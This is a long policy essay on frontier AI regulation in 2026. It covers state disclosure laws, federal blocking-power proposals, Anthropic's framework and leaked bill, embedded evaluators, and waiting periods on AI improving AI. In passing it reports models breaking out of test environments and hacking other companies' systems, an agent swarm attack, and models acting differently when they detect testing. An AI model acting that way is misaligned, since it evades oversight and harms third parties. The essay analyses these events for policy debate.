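The three laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended bill from the New York State Senate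 (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of signature | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
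| What large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk tests with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| What they must send the state | Summaries of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
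| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027; framework on 1 January 2028 |

The fines are small, since a million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face one. Employees may be a stronger check. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of California's final text, bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for such warnings. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's amended text does not.

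Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as a move from transparency to verification. The company pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Auditors may read unredacted documents, though the company can stop them from taking notes or copies. They verify that the company has met the law's requirements but are not required to judge whether the model is safe, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

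The audits also start late, becoming compulsory nearly 18 months after the governor's signature. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November, they will grow about thirtyfold in that time.

### What the disclosures have revealed

There is little official evidence yet about how well these laws work. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until then the public can read the companies' frameworks and test summaries, but the incident reports are exempt from public-records laws.

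Even the official summaries may contain little, because the laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. On a plain reading, the attack by a swarm of AI agents that Amodei cited in September would not count unless it injured someone, caused damage on a catastrophic scale, or involved the agents deceiving their developer in a way that made catastrophe more likely. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft of weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The point of gathering evidence early is to learn from near misses, but the laws that replaced SB 1047 let companies decide whether to report most of them.

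Another weakness is that all three laws let a company redact trade secrets as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, made for a similar reason, show how much such an exception can cover.

Another problem with the disclosure-first plan is that evidence of danger arrived faster than the laws meant to collect it. When Amodei decided in June 2026 that disclosure was no longer enough, SB 53 had been in force for about five months, New York's law had not yet started, and Illinois's governor had not yet signed that state's. Amodei's main example was Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model, and he did not credit any disclosure law with exposing the danger.

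Amodei would still wait to write the much tougher controls that he thinks AI may need if it comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Waiting is a problem because, by his own account, the first policy responses are already at least a year behind the technology.

### Deciding early without guessing

A legislature could pass a strict rule that takes effect only when a model reaches a measured threshold. The threshold could be a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, rather than AI's contribution to research, and the rule would never apply if no model acquired that ability. This is a good answer to the concern that waiting forfeits the chance to act, since the rule would already be law, but it does less to address the concern that early rules miss the real risks, because the drafters still have to choose which abilities to measure.

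All three state laws already require large developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company decides where its thresholds lie and what happens when a model crosses them. The dispute between Anthropic and METR over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research shows why a company should not be the only judge of whether a threshold has been crossed. A trigger based on compute is simpler, because a developer knows in advance how much it plans to use and outsiders can check, but any fixed number gradually becomes obsolete as algorithms improve.

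Expiry dates guard against rules that outlive their usefulness. If a law lapses after two years, legislators must reconsider it with two more years of evidence, and a requirement that has become pointless disappears unless someone defends it. But expiry dates don't catch risks that the drafters overlooked, and a deadlocked legislature could let a vital rule lapse. They therefore suit costly rules based on uncertain forecasts better than they suit incident reporting, which is cheap and useful under almost any forecast. SB 53 has no expiry date. Instead, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

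Delegated rule-making lets an agency fill in or update the details without going back to the legislature. SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the compute threshold every year, with the approval of a nine-member board. New York kept a modest version of this idea. The State Senate's text creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, and the office could probably use that power to ask for reports of the near misses that the statute leaves out. Of these devices, delegation responds best to both complaints, because an agency can act early and correct itself later. But it brings back Hayek's problem, since the officials will know less than the companies they regulate. Voters also have less say over an agency's rules than over a statute. Confining the agency to disclosure, as New York mostly does,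 limits the damage from a bad rule.

An agency with such powers needs staff who can understand a model's test results. California and Illinois have given the job to their emergency-management agencies and New York to its financial regulator, none of which was set up to study AI. New York and Illinois do charge large developers for the cost of running the system, and that money could pay for specialists. Hiring specialists and collecting better data on incidents and jobs makes sense whichever risk proves important, so the objection to early rules hardly applies to these steps. However, even well-informed officials cannot stop anything without legal powers.

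MacAskill and Moorhouse take preparation well beyond the regulation of AI companies. They argue that future AI may solve many of the problems it creates, but that some will arrive before AI is good enough to help, and that some solutions are possible only in advance. Their proposals are to:

- prevent extreme concentrations of power, for instance by spreading datacentres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties
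- make it likelier that the politicians and executives with most power over AI are competent and accountable
- build and test AI tools that help people reason, negotiate and make decisions
- remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI
- start designing institutions for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space
- improve public and official understanding of rapid AI progress, so that leaders need less time to catch up in a crisis

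Better tools and better-informed leaders would be useful in almost any future, and a government could abandon efforts to provide them with little loss if those efforts failed. Rules for property in space are a more speculative use of legislators' time, since they depend on guesses about what anyone will be able to do there. The case for acting early is strongest for the distribution of power. Companies and governments are more likely to agree to share control while none of them knows which would have to give it up, and a government that waits for proof that one of them has become dominant may be unable to reverse it. Spreading datacentres among more countries could help share control, but it would also give thieves and hostile states more places to steal model weights from, so each site would need strong security from the start.

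## Should governments be able to block a dangerous model?

Under the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, a company could publish tests showing that its new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and still release it. The company would break those laws only if it lied, left out something required or ignored its own safety framework. Publishing test results protects people only if someone acts on them. Car buyers avoid cars that do badly in crash tests because they could be hurt in one, but an AI company's customers bear almost none of the risk of a pandemic, so they have little reason to switch to another company.

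In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would copy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States. A government with similar powers over AI could block or reverse a model's release.

### Anthropic's framework

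Anthropic (2026) published the details the same month in its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of that in the state laws. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that builds a very capable model before it has many customers. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests a threshold based on abilities might then make more sense.

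Developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results with each significantly more capable model. At least every six months, they would also publish a report on their overall risks, including those from any substantially riskier models they used only internally.

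Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to bring in an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator could read the unredacted reports, use the most capable models and question the staff. It would publish a review that said whether the company's redactions were justified and whether it disagreed about the level of risk. The company could protect trade secrets but generally could not restrict what else the evaluator published. Anthropic recognises that companies might choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

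A government agency could act if it found one of four faults:

- the developer had not completed or published the required tests and reports
- the evaluator was unqualified or not independent
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected the fault or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic is much less definite here than elsewhere, presenting these powers as a possible approach and listing optional limits on them, such as making the agency sue for every remedy or forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. A legislature that followed the framework could therefore create either a strong regulator or a very weak one.

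Blocking a release achieves little if a thief already has the model weights. Developers would therefore have to protect their weights and training systems against outsiders and their own staff, test those defences regularly by attacking them, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found. Evaluators with access to less restricted versions of a model would need comparable security.

Under the framework, developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, a longer deadline than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But any theft of a covered model's weights would count as a serious incident, even if it hurt no one, which would close one of the gaps in the state laws. The framework keeps those laws' narrow definition of a reportable loss of control.

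### How far the aircraft comparison holds

An aircraft maker must show that a design meets published safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it, and officials can ground a whole fleet if something goes wrong. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. Independent testing and a power of recall would be useful for AI too. The crashes are also a warning about private testers, because the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Amodei would accept either a government tester or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

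Aviation has good standards because engineers understand how aircraft fail and investigators have studied decades of crashes. AI has no equivalent, and nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, as Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. A wing bends the same way on a test rig as in flight, but a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft.

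The lack of standards also shifts the burden of proof. The FAA refuses approval until the maker has demonstrated safety. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that has completed its paperwork and had a proper evaluation may go ahead unless somebody finds a significant risk. This favours the developer whenever the evidence is unclear, as it often will be for the newest models.

A check that applies only at release would also come too late to prevent harm a model does during testing or internal use. An airliner endangers few people before it enters service, but a company may use a new model internally for months before selling it. In November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems.

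### Who could say no

OpenAI had published its blueprint eight days before Anthropic's. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without its findings. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The blueprint would also leave companies liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection for those that had followed the rules, but it does not specify the legal standard. Liability is a poor substitute for prevention in the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. One advantage of giving the evaluator only an advisory role is that officials cannot use it to punish a company they dislike.

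Congress has since moved towards stronger powers. In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu and others proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By early December there were three broader proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

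Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals discussed here, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs and two colleagues, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and give the government some power over the pace of development.

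| Proposal | Who tests | What they test | What the government could stop | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus yearly private audits | Severe risks before release; compliance with the rules | Nothing directly | Overrides state rules on the same risks |
| Anthropic's framework | Private evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | Four catastrophic risks | New releases; in extreme cases, models already in use | Overrides state rules only where a strong federal system replaces them |
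| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Catastrophic risks | Dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models before release | Any covered release without approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models before internal or outside use, against government standards | Dangerous models, with emergency orders | Leaves stronger laws in place |

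Of the three, the SAFE AI Act best addresses dangers that arise before a model is released. It is also the only one with a formal Republican backer. Its main weakness is delay. The emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

The European Union can already block a dangerous model from its market. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, while the American state laws cap fines at a few million dollars. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have no power over a model that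 escapes during a company's own tests. The Commission also cannot stop a company from selling a model outside the EU.

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start. This timetable is much faster than a legislature's, but a company could abandon its commitments without breaking any law.

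### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly has inspectors working on site at American nuclear power plants. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and argued that the law should require them at every such company.

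On 20 October 2026 METR, an outside reviewer, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from its models acting on aims of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

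The last finding is a strong argument for outside access, because nobody could have reached it from published documents. The review as a whole is more troubling for laws that rely on an evaluator to find danger. METR agreed that the risk was low, though the evidence for this was poor, so an agency would probably have had no grounds to act under Anthropic's framework. A rule requiring the company to demonstrate safety might have produced a different result.

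An assurance that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also becomes outdated as models improve. METR's separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in that time. An evaluator who is at the company every day can examine each new model as staff begin to use it, and can see incidents the company might not think to report.

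Inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions, so the government would need to rotate them. It would also need enough specialists, though Khan notes that there are only about five frontier companies. Khan adds that a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Government evaluators could also give the regulator their full findings even when trade secrets prevented publication, whereas METR had to let Anthropic redact its report on the speed-up.

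### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was weaker than the framework in several respects.

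Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency or official could have suspended a model. Under the June framework, by contrast, an agency might have acted because a developer had skipped an evaluation or given its evaluator too little access.

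*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it would be the reason for the case, but listing only the harms of blocking would help the company's lawyers.

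Evaluators would have certified themselves, and Commerce could never have set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest, least demanding checks. Hashim did find improvements over the July version of the FRONTIER Act, including good security rules and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research.

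Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's ideas into legal language at policymakers' request and did not include everything the company wanted. He added that the damage thresholds came from California law and might need revisiting. He argued that blocking a model is a substantial power and courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He promised to rewrite the section on state law.

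Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced by Cimino's comparison of the court procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. He replied that those are ordinary dangers, where a court can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He pointed out that even workplace safety law comes close to this, because it lets officials obtain an emergency court order without notice. He thought a quick procedure was even more important because the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen.

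Amodei answered Calvin later in October, and Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better and took responsibility, but he defended the company's record. He said it had supported California's SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also repeated his long-standing view that a responsible company has more influence if it is among the leaders. The draft fits awkwardly with that view, because Anthropic used its influence to offer Congress something weaker than its own published proposals. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text himself and that the team had exceeded its task.

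### What happens to state law

Much of the anger was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The draft would have replaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, but left laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Hashim reports that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

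There is a reasonable case for a single national rule, since a model released in one state is available in all of them and companies would rather not follow fifty sets of requirements. Cimino pointed out that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He added that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation.

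Preempting state laws is a mistake if the federal replacement is weak or late. In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress copy the state laws and then override them, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI had the methods to replace them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged a June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte to be the best federal framework yet, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Congress could avoid a gap by letting state rules lapse only once the federal system is running.

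Lawmakers' views on overriding state AI laws have shifted quickly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that June draft, would still have overridden the main state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft giving the government power to block unsafe models would have done the same. None of the three proposals under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". State laws would stay in force during the Act's 18-month delay, so there would at least be some rules in that period.

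### Capture, favouritism and small companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics accuse AI companies of this in two opposite ways. A draft executive order from the Trump administration blamed SB 53 and similar laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here’s the draft Trump executive order on AI*. On this view, companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that burden their rivals. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws and calls the leaked bill a bad joke.

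The leaked bill supports Merchant's accusation better than it supports the administration's. Its most criticised provisions would have protected Anthropic's large competitors from the government as well as they protected Anthropic. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed the most direct remedy, which is for the government to set binding standards itself and require independent audits. Officials would still depend on the companies for technical knowledge, so they would need their own experts and an open process for changing the rules. The SAFE AI Act, one of the December proposals, goes well beyond what either Anthropic or OpenAI proposed in June, which suggests that regulatory capture is far from complete.

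Favouritism is the more serious objection to a blocking power. A president could delay the models of a company that had criticised him and approve those of a friendlier one. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft defensively because a capricious administration had already targeted it. Mowshowitz argues that the government already takes models down. It did so with Anthropic's Fable 5, in an improvised way that he believes damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. If he is right, the government would still have an informal blocking power without a formal one, and companies would have no rules to rely on and no right of appeal.

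Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike and could not favour or penalise a developer for unrelated reasons. Developers could challenge its decisions in a fast-track court process. One option would let the agency act immediately in an emergency, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is close to the quick, challengeable procedure Mowshowitz asks for, and a better compromise than the one in the leaked bill. Court review would not stop an official from privately threatening a company, because a company that gives in would not go to court. Publishing evaluators' findings would help a little by making unequal treatment easier to spot.

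Most of these plans place lighter demands on small developers. Anthropic's thresholds exclude any company with under $500 million in AI revenue and under $1 billion in research spending. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements with the size of the developer. Small companies run into difficulty when they grow. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and argues that their effect on competition depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Public funding for a company's first evaluation would reduce the cost of entry.

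Exempting small developers also leaves a gap like the one Newsom saw in SB 1047, because their models can be just as dangerous. The second part of Anthropic's framework therefore recommends public investment in defences that make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, whichever model the attacker uses, though those defences take years to build.

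## Should the law limit how fast AI improves AI?

AI that builds better AI could leave less time for legislatures to pass laws, agencies to hire specialists, and evaluators to examine models. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes roughly half of AI's progress over five years to better software (training methods, data and tools) and the rest to growth in computing power. If AI took over all AI research, software might improve ten times as fast. With computing power still growing at its old rate, AI as a whole would then advance about five and a half times as fast as before. Most of the SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal proposals, would take effect 18 months after passage. At the faster rate, AI would make about eight years' worth of progress in that time.

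The speed-up could be much smaller, because good ideas get harder to find and testing them takes compute. The presentation doesn't treat any such obstacle as decisive, and warns that the fastest progress might come just as models acquire extremely dangerous abilities. A power to block dangerous models would then be of little use if new models arrived faster than anyone could test them.

### What the extra time is for

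In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wanted the option to slow down and noted that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone. Two months later, Amodei went further and called for an actual slowdown.

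Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability without halting them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

Amodei's first concern was that AI's ability to build AI could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The attack by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him, because he feared that within 6 to 12 months similar agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

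Amodei still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have put the time to good use. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly, so researchers could not study those problems in them. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment (making models act as people intend) before AI reaches critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology.

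The bacteria comparison is a problem for his own plan, because the models of 2026 may be equally poor guides to the far more capable ones that worry him. This is a reason to prefer a delay after each new model to one long pause now, since researchers would have time to study each generation.

### The November plan

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. Three concern oversight: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators. They resemble Anthropic's June framework but cover more of a company's internal work. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block internal training and use as well as releases, but would have to follow a defined procedure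 to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei would let states pass stronger rules in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law.

The other two principles concern speed. Amodei's "speed limit" is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Parekh, in *AI* (2026), believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to propose such a limit.

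The fifth principle, pacing, would moderate the rate of progress across the industry. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested two ways to do this. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer.

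Lifland prefers limits on research compute. He thinks disputes over whether a model is safe enough will be unavoidable because risk assessment is still so crude. Inspectors can measure chip use much more easily than safety. But a compute limit gives companies no particular reason to invest in safety, and it would constrain them less as better algorithms let them do more research with the same chips.

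Anthropic is trying weaker versions of these rules on itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though it may still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the period. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and promised to extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by then.

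Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Staff and models together have found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in the company's systems. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved the filters that detect misuse.

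### What a waiting period costs

Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast as the previous model did, and a company has to wait w days before using it. Research continues at the old speed during the wait, so in w days the company does work that would have taken w/m days with the new model. The wait therefore costs

w − w/m = w(1 − 1/m)

days of progress at the new speed. If the new model doubles the speed of research (m = 2), Anthropic's 14 days cost 7 days and a 90-day wait costs 45.

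The table carries this over six generations of models, each of which speeds up research by the same factor.

| Speed-up from each new model | Combined speed-up after six models | Total delay with 14-day waits | With 60-day waits | With 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3 times | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 1.5 times | 11 times | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| 2 times | 64 times | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
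| Upper limit: no research during the wait | n/a | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

These totals assume that the company cannot save up ideas or computing power during a wait and catch up afterwards, and that each model takes longer to develop than the wait lasts. The second assumption would fail if research became dozens of times faster, because the company might finish a model before it was allowed to use the previous one. The formula would no longer apply, but the company would still have to do its research with models at least 90 days old.

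Detailed modelling gives results of a similar size. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that 14-day waiting periods would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because a company can keep using its best approved model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Lifland uses his organisation's model to estimate that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges and generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They also depend on the same underlying model as Gould and Bostock's figures, so the two sets of results do not confirm each other.

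On any of these estimates, Amodei's waiting period would add much less than the extra year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk. If each model doubled the speed of research, a one-year delay over six generations would require waits of about four months, and a two-year delay would require waits of about eight months. His proposal lets an agency lengthen the wait, so the law could eventually produce a delay that long.

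Anthropic's six-week training delay seems to achieve even less. Amodei calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company's research continues during the delay, so Lifland calculates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. He thinks the 14-day wait matters more, provided Anthropic maintains it.

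Another benefit of a waiting period, besides the total delay, is that it gives outsiders a chance to find faults in a model before the model helps to build its successor. METR's study of the speed-up at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into 60 or 14. For outside scrutiny, the choice between 60 and 90 days matters more than the modest difference in total delay suggests.

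### Calls for a full stop

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day commitment is extremely inadequate. He compares it to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is somewhere nearby and slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström assumes that AI will escape human control after six more generations and, generously, that no research happens during each wait. On those assumptions, the total delay is 84 days, the upper limit in the table.

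He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every opportunity to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei has long held that a careful company has more influence near the front of the field. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, which is not worth it if even the safest company is not safe enough.

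One option between continuing and stopping for good is a temporary pause by a single company. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other company follows. He was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against pausing alone. Irving argues that a temporary pause limits what the company can lose, and that the company can define the pause to suit its own teams without first negotiating terms with competitors. He also doubts that a promise to pause if others do is necessarily easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies tend not to do.

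Lifland wants an immediate pause and would use the time to seek an international deal. If China refused, he would resume AI development as slowly as possible without losing to China. If only the democracies slowed down, they might gain an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and America's lead over China is far shorter than that.

Public pressure on Anthropic has also grown. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Shortly before, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.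 The statement is evidence of distrust in Anthropic but not necessarily of support for a halt. That distrust is a reason to put the waiting period into law, because Anthropic could end a voluntary experiment at any time.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

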